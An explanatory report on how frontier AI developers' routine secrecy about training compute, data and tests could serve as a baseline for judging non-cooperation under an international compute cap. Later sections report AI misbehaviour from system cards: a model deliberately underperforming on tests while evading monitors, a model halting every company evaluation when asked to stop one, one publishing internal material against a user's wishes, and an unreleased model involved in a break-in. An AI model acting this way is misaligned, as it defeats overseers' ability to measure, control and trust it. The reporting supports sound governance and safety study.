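# The normal secrecy of frontier AI developers as a baseline for judging non-cooperation

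## What would it mean to judge a developer against normal secrecy?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, train the most capable general-purpose AI models or models close behind them. They keep much about these models secret, including how much computing power and what data went into training them, and many internal test results. Some researchers want governments to agree on international limits to AI development. Under such an agreement, secrecy would be hard to interpret, because a developer that broke the limits would have good reason to keep quiet, but developers that respected them would also keep quiet for their own reasons. One response is to treat ordinary secrecy as a baseline and take notice only when a developer withholds more than that.

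Suppose an agreement caps the computation that anyone may use to train a single model. A developer in a member country releases a new model, and when a journalist asks how much computation it took, the company declines to answer. Nine comparable developers have released models that year, and they all decline too. If one of the ten exceeded the cap, an observer who treats refusal as a warning sign still has ten suspects, so the refusals don't help identify the violator.

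If the other nine companies instead published figures below the cap and the tenth still declined, the tenth would stand out even though its own behaviour had not changed, and somebody ought to ask why it refused. The reason may be innocent, such as a cautious legal department, and some of the nine published figures may be false. The strength of the refusal as evidence of a violation depends on how much more likely a violator is to refuse than a compliant developer, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. When everybody refuses, violators and compliant developers are equally likely to refuse, so the observer learns nothing from a refusal.

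### What the developer declines to say

A current AI model is a file of up to trillions of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer passes data (text, code, images and so on) through it, measures how far the output is from its target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The long initial stage is called pre-training. Shorter rounds afterwards, called post-training, adapt the model to particular uses. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and modify it.

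Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Evaluations test what the model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Developers publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that also describes its risks and safeguards. Many have also published a safety framework, a policy on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if a model crosses a given threshold.

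Proposals for an agreement focus mostly on compute, partly because it drives progress and partly because it leaves physical traces. The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, attributes recent advances to more compute, better algorithms and larger, better datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Of those inputs, only compute requires warehouses of specialised chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that this makes it easier for governments to place checkable controls on chips than on data or algorithms.

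A developer can give more than one honest answer when asked how much compute it used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that quoted only the original run could therefore give a true figure below the threshold for a model that is above it. An outsider can't work out the total from the model's performance alone, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. A strong new model may reflect a very large run or a smaller, more efficient one.

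### What an agreement might limit

No government has signed an agreement of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, has made an unusually detailed proposal for one. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it too soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains full draft text for a coalition led by the United States and China.

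Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without telling anyone. Between those limits, the member state must report the run to a technical body before it starts and provide the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. The text also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, although the commentary beside it describes these runs as needing to be reported but not approved. The draft describes its figures as guesses that need further study.

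Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Buying that many cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would need about six years to perform the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art in August 2025. The proposed ban's threshold is therefore below what leading developers were already using, and by Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. California's threshold is a hundred times higher than the ban's, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

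A cap is only one thing that states might agree on. Harack and colleagues sort the possibilities into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how AI is developed and deployed. The opening case belongs to the regulating family, which is among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states assess each other's compliance. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three example goals: confirming that there is no oversized training run, locating AI chips, and confirming that evaluation results are authentic.

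Diplomacy has so far produced much looser arrangements, none of which limits training. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they will share testing methods. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Some people inside the industry are pressing for something firmer. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies ask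 the US government to back work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They do not call for a stop or a pause, and they acknowledge that the tools do not exist yet.

### Secret from whom?

The person asking in the opening case was a journalist, which matters because the company could have given the exact figure to its own government the day before it refused.

Judging a developer's secrecy requires distinguishing between three audiences. The public sees only what the developer publishes. A government may receive more in confidence. A verification body, which checks compliance with the agreement, may receive different information from either, and may be an international agency or the government of another member state. Giving information to a regulator or verification body without publishing it is confidential disclosure, and an outsider who looks only at the company's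 website will mistake it for no disclosure.

According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary of SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" but report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. Someone comparing two companies' websites could therefore conclude that both were hiding their risk assessments when both had filed them with the state.

The draft agreement also relies on confidential disclosure. Staff of the technical body would examine training data under supervision, with every access logged, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. The body would have a duty to protect commercial and state secrets, for which the draft cites the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. But the technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United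 States and China so that each can run its own checks. Training data from a developer in either country would therefore in effect be open to the other country's government.

A law-abiding company could therefore be frank with its own government and still resist the verification body. Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance also makes them less secure. A developer might also publish a compute figure for every model but refuse to let inspectors confirm any of them. Everyone except the inspectors would then see it as the most open company in the industry.

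### Three baselines

An observer needs a baseline to call a refusal abnormal, and there are three candidates. A developer departs from a baseline when it discloses less than the observer would expect from that baseline.

The peer baseline is what comparable developers disclose and withhold during the same period. The company in the opening case has done nothing unusual by this standard, because the other nine all refused too. The test's main attraction is that anyone can apply it using public information. Its weakness is that the baseline moves. If the whole industry stops publishing compute figures over a couple of years, observers end up knowing much less even though no company ever departed from its peers. The result also depends on which developers count as comparable, since adding a few academic laboratories that publish everything would make all ten companies look secretive.

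The self-declared baseline is what the developer has previously disclosed or promised to disclose. If a company gave compute figures for its last three models, or committed in its safety framework to giving them, then refusing to give them for its next model is a departure even if every rival also withholds them, and an observer can ask what changed. The drawback is that this test can discourage openness, because it is hardest on the developers that have been most open, while a company that never published or promised anything cannot fail it.

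The required baseline is what a law or the agreement obliges a developer to disclose, and to whom. No article of the draft agreement obliges a company to answer a journalist, so the refusal in the opening case does not fall below this baseline. A refusal would fall below it if the technical body had asked about a run in the monitored band. Under the draft, the body may deny permission for the run if it does not get sufficient access to the data, whatever the reason. But the duty to report lies with the member state, not the company. If the company told its government everything and the government did not pass it on, the government is the one failing to cooperate.

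Required baselines cover only some areas today. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. *SB 53* also mentions an older California requirement that developers post documentation about training data on their websites. A company that owed this documentation and published none would fall below the required baseline even if all its rivals did the same, though it would then match the peer baseline.

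### Secretive, in breach, or doing prohibited work

When people hear that a company "won't say" how it trained a model, they tend to conflate three conclusions: that the developer is secretive, that it broke a duty to disclose, and that it is doing prohibited work. The opening case supports only the first, which is true of all ten companies and close to an industry norm. CADE's summary of the International AI Safety Report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, says that developers often keep proprietary control over key information.

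To show a breach of duty, an observer has to name the duty, the audience and the deadline, and even then the breach may not involve anything worse. For example, the draft's rule for counting operations uses either the raw total or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer that trains in an 8-bit format might count two of its operations as one standard operation, arrive at 6 × 10^21 and conclude that the run falls below the reporting line. But the raw total is 1.2 × 10^22, which is above the line, so the developer should have reported the run. The run is still about one eightieth of the size that the draft forbids outright.

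The converse case is more worrying. A developer could keep a spotless disclosure record, reporting every declared run on time and answering every question about those runs truthfully, while training something far over the cap on chips that nobody knows it has. Breaching a disclosure duty and doing prohibited work can therefore each happen without the other, so evidence of one counts as evidence of the other only with some further argument. It helps to state the accusation as something an inspector could test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. "This model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train" is a claim of that kind, unlike "this company is being open with us."

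At one point, the draft agreement combines two of the conclusions by directing parties to assume that any AI development that is unauthorised by the technical body and violates the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. Read narrowly, this covers training runs above the ban threshold, but a broad reading would also include the developer that miscounted its 8-bit operations, which seems harsh. Even the broad reading applies only if someone has established that a training run took place, which an unanswered question does not do.

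Elsewhere the draft sets out the order of events more carefully. A state with a concern notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify. If that fails, the matter can go to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, which may ask for documents or call for an inspection before deciding whether a violation occurred. A finding of violation can lead to extra monitoring, the loss of AI hardware or sanctions. The draft also lets member states take military action against AI hardware as a last resort if there is credible evidence of a forbidden project.

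## What do developers reveal about how their models are built?

Whether a refusal is unusual depends on how many comparable developers answer the same question. Several research groups have counted how many developers disclose facts that would matter under a compute cap, such as the amount of computation, the hardware and the data used in a training run. The largest developers now publish very little of this information, although some used to publish more.

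### How the norm moved

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (weights), in a long research paper. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the series, contrasts that paper with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which was also substantial but omitted the model's architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute and how the company had put the training data together. OpenAI has spread its disclosures about more recent models across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

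Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which probably reflects missing reports more than a halt in growth.

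Training code has become scarcer too. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as came without any. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 (84%) came without training code, four had open-source code, and 11 had restrictive licences or an unclear status. These figures cover only prominent models, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, selects notable models for their performance, historical significance or citations.

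### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they tell the public about their flagship models. Of these, 34 cover the resources and methods used to build the model (the "upstream" indicators), 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it.

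The team asked 23 companies to write a report answering every indicator, and seven agreed. It compiled reports itself for six more that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it searched company websites, model cards, code repositories and regulatory filings, and a Chinese-speaking author reviewed the untranslated material. An AI agent searched the same sources in parallel. On the upstream indicators, the agent found at most one extra item per company, so careless searching probably does not explain the low scores there.

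Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company, including those that had not written a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. Companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators on average, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. That is a large increase for a final average of about 41, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort its staff put into answering.

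The scoring also gives no credit for partial answers. A point usually means that the public got the information, but a company can earn one without disclosing it by explaining that another firm holds the information and naming that firm, or in most cases by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

### What thirteen companies disclosed

IBM earned all 34 upstream points. Mistral and Midjourney, which makes image generators, earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. The average score was 9.2 and the median was 6.

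Those totals mix items of very different importance for a compute cap, so the table separates them. The middle column covers all 13 companies, and the next covers only the seven that train models nearest the frontier: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. That selection is debatable, but adding Amazon and Mistral would not change any of the zeros. The counts for hardware and basic properties follow from the published scores by elimination.

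| Item disclosed | Of 13 | Of the 7 nearest the frontier | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | 9 | 5 | All except Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Type and amount of training hardware | 4 | 1 | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 | 0 | IBM, Writer |
| Size of the training data | 5 | 3 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
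| Main sources of licensed data | 1 | 0 | IBM |
| Basic properties, including model size | 6 | 3 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Training code | 1 | 0 | IBM |
| Weights | 5 | 3 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
| Cost of building the model | 2 | 0 | IBM, Writer |

No frontier developer in the index disclosed the compute used for its final training run, the figure that a compute cap would depend on. The two companies that did disclose it build much smaller models for business customers. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the models outsiders believe used the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least. IBM and Writer are therefore poor comparisons for a company suspected of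 breaking a cap, and without them the baseline for this item is that no company discloses it.

The compute provider was the only upstream item that a clear majority of developers disclosed. They gave away little by doing so, since seven of the nine only stated that they use their own data centres. Knowing the provider helps an inspector decide where to look, but reveals little about any particular run.

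The strict scoring on hardware gives no credit for some useful information. Meta earned no point because it gave the type of chip used for Llama 4 but not the number of chips. However, it did report a total of 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Chip-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating training compute, because a thousand chips might have run for a week or for half a year. AI21 Labs earned its point by stating that it had used "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, but that isn't enough to work out the compute.

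Developers also disclose very little about their data. The index covers five properties of training data, including its size and its mix of languages and subjects. Five companies disclosed the size, and the rest disclosed none of the five properties. Companies earned an average of 31% of the available points for disclosing how they acquire data, and only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned more than half. OpenAI earned one point out of 12. Press reports have described many licensing deals with publishers, but only IBM named its licensed sources.

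Disclosure of training data may change soonest, because California and the European Union now both require summaries of that data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The EU could not impose penalties until August 2026, well after Wan and colleagues finished scoring. Orr argues that the summaries do not reveal the practices and reasoning behind a dataset, so a company could comply fully and still disclose little about how it chose its data.

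The index covers model size only as part of a broader indicator for basic properties. Five of the six companies that met this indicator also release their models' weights, which reveals model size anyway because anyone with the file can count the parameters.

Some pairs of companies disclose similar information. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, Amazon and Google on 82, and Alibaba and DeepSeek on 88. Some of the overlap arises because any two companies that disclose very little will score the same on most indicators. But OpenAI and Anthropic score in the middle of the index, where there is more room to differ. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong, coordinates what its members disclose.

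### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Most of the 2025 drop could have come from changes in what the team measured and which developers it scored, rather than from developers across the industry becoming more secretive.

The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators, and only nine carry over unchanged. The team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones, often deliberately raising the standard. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

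The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14, which lowered the average without any of them having become more secretive. The nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of only five or six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Meta fell 29 points and Mistral 37, together more than the nine companies' combined net fall, while IBM and Writer rose sharply.

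Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Reports that companies write themselves score about twice as high as those the team compiles, partly because companies use them to release facts that were not public before. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. According to Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Declining to fill in a long questionnaire is a kind of withdrawal, but a milder one than taking back facts already given. The rise in 2024 is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since the team first asked companies to write reports that year.

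Some of the decline in disclosure is real. Wan and colleagues list cases where a company disclosed information for an indicator in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI, for example, had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and then stopped doing so. These examples don't show how common such reversals were. The index is good evidence of what each company disclosed in 2025, but weak evidence of how fast the norm is changing.

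### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Releasing a model's weights does not reveal the data or computation used to produce them. In the Transparency Index, the five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but the advantage came from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 80. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30, below the mean for all 13 companies.

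*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators, all relevant to pre-training, to 41 releases from 17 model families, with a cutoff of late August 2026. The 27 releases that offer the weights and little else met an average of 5.19 of the 24 requirements, and none scored above 10. The 14 that also provide substantial access to training code and data met an average of 16.07, and none scored below 14.

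Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of their training data, but only five adequately explained how the developer acquired it, and none gave its mix of subjects or provided training code. Only two of all 41 releases met the requirement on compute for the final training run. Some others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail to earn the point. An AI model did the first pass of the scoring, and both authors then checked every entry, although the second checker could see the existing scores. Small differences between families are therefore unreliable, but the compute finding does not depend on a small difference.

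Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases within ten model families. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek scored 6 for three releases in a row and then 5, 4 and 3, because its later documents contained less, not because it withdrew old ones. Alibaba's Qwen dropped to 3 for two releases before returning to 5.

How open DeepSeek looks depends on the baseline. It placed third of 13 on compute in the Transparency Index because it disclosed its hardware, provider, training time and how it divides compute between teams. It looks unusually open compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, which earned no compute points, but it has become less open than it was with its earlier releases. An American observer and a Chinese one could each cite real numbers to accuse the other country's developers of secrecy. Stanford HAI has a similar problem comparing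 the two countries. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but recent figures cannot confirm this because the American developers have not reported their compute directly.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes an audit of the documentation for 39 models. Architecture was almost fully documented, at 97%, while documentation of compute and energy was the lowest of any area, at 11.5%. Only seven models had full documentation of how the developer selected and prepared the data.

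### New disclosures in late 2026

The leading American developers became slightly more open in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic had earned no credit on that subject in the index a year earlier.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports OpenAI's internal measurements of pre-training loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use it as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026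 than from 2022 to 2025. Twelve days after OpenAI's publication, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve and noted that labs rarely share this kind of data.

A loss curve shows the result of pre-training but not what went into it. A larger run, cleaner data or a better algorithm could each produce the same drop in loss. Kaplan points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A developer could therefore use much more computation in that stage without changing its loss curve, and a rule that counts all training would need to account for it. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI tested the models on text from its own codebase.

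Two developers are too few to establish a norm, but if Google, xAI and the leading Chinese companies also published a curve, declining to publish one would become a departure from the peer baseline.

### How outsiders estimate compute

When a developer does not disclose its training compute, Epoch AI tries to estimate it. Stanford HAI describes three methods, and which one can be used depends on what the developer has revealed.

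The best method for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 7.38 million H100 hours for Llama 4. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so the total is at most 2.7 × 10^25 operations. But chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and an outsider usually has to guess how much. The total is 8 × 10^24 if the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed, and 1.3 × 10^25 if they achieved 50%. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 to identify models that pose systemic risks, so for a single model of this size, the guess about efficiency would determine whether it crossed the threshold. Meta's figure also combines the hours for more than one model, so an outsider has to guess how to divide them.

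The next method is to calculate the number of operations from the architecture and the data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count. The method works well for open-weight models, most of which come with a figure for data size. It is little help with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which no longer publish parameter or token counts for their largest models. It also covers only the released model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that developers train many iterations and may release only the last.

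If neither method is feasible, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is the weakest method for checking a cap because it assumes that the developer is about as efficient as its rivals. The estimate will be too high if the developer has a better algorithm, and too low if it trains wastefully or deliberately makes its model score badly.

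Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports a training compute value for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. The dataset also excludes models that their developers never announced, and one would expect a model that violated an agreement to be among these. Epoch AI's first estimate above 10^26 operations was for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The paper projected that about 30 notable models would have passed that level by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

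In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and that many took far less, including models that advanced the frontier. This suggests that anyone who inferred Anthropic's compute from the strength of its models would have guessed too high, though it doesn't refute Epoch AI's projection, which covered the whole industry.

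However, McCandlish's statement gives an upper bound, which is useful to an inspector only if it is close to the limit being checked. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. McCandlish's statement is consistent with a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 90 times that limit, and with a run of 9 × 10^23, which is within it.

### Total compute and spending

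Outsiders have better information about how much computing power a developer has in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates this total as an equivalent number of H100 chips. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The last figure corresponds to about 1.7 million H100s, based on the power that each generation of chips draws and an assumption about OpenAI's mix of chips.

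OpenAI's spending provides an independent check on the number of chips. The press reported that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing that by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar number. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The agreement between the two chip estimates is reassuring, though Epoch AI calls them more tentative than its usual work. The estimates exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25% and at most 50%.

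There is less evidence about other developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a million H100s or more at the end of 2025, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic. It estimates that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned roughly five million, but its AI lab shares them with cloud customers and other parts of the company, and Epoch AI can only guess that the lab uses less than half. These totals can also change quickly, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

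None of this reveals what the chips were doing. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents ran at 40% of their peak speed on a single job, they would perform 10^26 operations in under two days and 10^24 in about 25 minutes. No developer would train a model that way, because the chips are spread over many sites and some are needed to serve customers. But a training run large enough to break the draft agreement's ban would use such a small share of the year's computing that it couldn't be detected from the electricity capacity or the annual bill.

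## What do developers reveal about tests, unreleased models and incidents?

Developers reveal a little more when they publish test results than when they disclose electricity capacity or annual spending, because describing what a model can do also confirms that it exists. Frontier developers publish long reports on the models they release but much less about the models they keep inside the company. Prohibited work would probably be among those internal models, since a developer that had broken a training limit would have good reason not to release the result.

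### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, is nearly 250 pages long. Anthropic tested whether the model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. It also tested alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also covers cyberattacks and alignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on weapons, cybersecurity, and whether the model notices it is being tested or underperforms on purpose.

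The cards are little help with a compute cap. Anthropic's section on training describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web material, other public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. OpenAI's mentions diverse datasets and a filtering process. Neither gives an amount of data or compute.

Both companies are much more open about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's safety framework, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it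 could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking challenges from a public benchmark, and it solved all of them on every attempt. It was also the first model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a corporate network, which the tester estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic also asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. All their plans had critical flaws, which is partly why Anthropic judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons.

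If Anthropic or OpenAI released its next flagship model without any results from cyberattack tests, it would clearly depart from its own past practice. The omission would probably also be unusual among developers, since Wan and colleagues found in the Transparency Index that companies tend to report tests of both capabilities and risks. But the companies often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the answers will score too well.

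### What readers of a card cannot check

The two cards describe many of the test methods. Because its biology trials take a long time, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, without the usual safeguards, and then used automated tests to check that the final model had similar abilities. OpenAI generated half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to get around a model's refusals) with an attacker that it had not used in training. But it warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because it keeps changing its datasets, policies and graders. Outsiders may therefore have no consistent series of scores for tracking a developer's models over several years.

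Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in its first month, correcting one set of health scores and removing a comparison chart it thought was confusing. It recorded the removal and the reason in a change log, so the missing chart is probably not a sign of concealment, even though an observer looking for withdrawn information would flag it.

Outside testers can fill some of the gaps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Epoch AI and to METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, before release, and OpenAI worked with the testing company Gray Swan on attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic also mentions government organisations in its overview of external testing but doesn't name them. The tests of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research were severely short of time, so Anthropic treats their results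 as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Developers who give outsiders non-public access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They put the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

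Developers sometimes publish a conclusion but withhold the main evidence for it. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and an agreement to slow AI development might well include a similar threshold. To look for such an acceleration, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, into a single capability score and compared how fast its best models had improved in a recent period and an earlier one. The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the company divided the periods.

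That looks like the acceleration in question, but Anthropic concluded that earlier AI models had not caused it. The people behind the advances told the company in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more detail. It also offers arguments that readers can at least examine, such as one based on a staff survey in which people estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculates that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on compute.

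The explanation is plausible, and a company would have good commercial reasons to keep a valuable research advance secret. But a developer whose AI models had produced the acceleration could say the same thing, and a reader of the card couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### Models in use before release

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model that it has built but not released, and may never release. Staff might use the model to write code, run experiments or test other models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than those available to the public. Developers may also run these models with fewer safeguards, particularly when testing the limits of what the models can do.

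Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later. The model was already capable enough to work on Anthropic's own code when staff got access, so a training run that broke a compute cap would have happened before then. An inspector who relied on system cards would have learned of the breach more than six weeks after it happened.

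The card is nevertheless unusually informative about those six weeks. For the first time, Anthropic had held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review. The review found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after staff began using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation anyone at the company was running. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes.

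Anthropic published all this even though it had decided not to make the model generally available, which it had never done before. It gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. If it had kept the model entirely to itself, no launch would have prompted a card.

OpenAI's card for Astra also has a section on internal deployment. It describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task, and an initial period of restricted use. It doesn't give the date internal use began, so a reader can't calculate how long OpenAI used the model before releasing it.

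Even a released model may not be fully open to outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so members of the public who test it can't directly see what the model would do without those safeguards.

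### The OpenAI model that broke out

The public learned about one unreleased model because it took part in a break-in at another company. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in May and June 2026 it began reinforcement learning runs for several research models it did not intend to release, including one it calls Internal Model 1.

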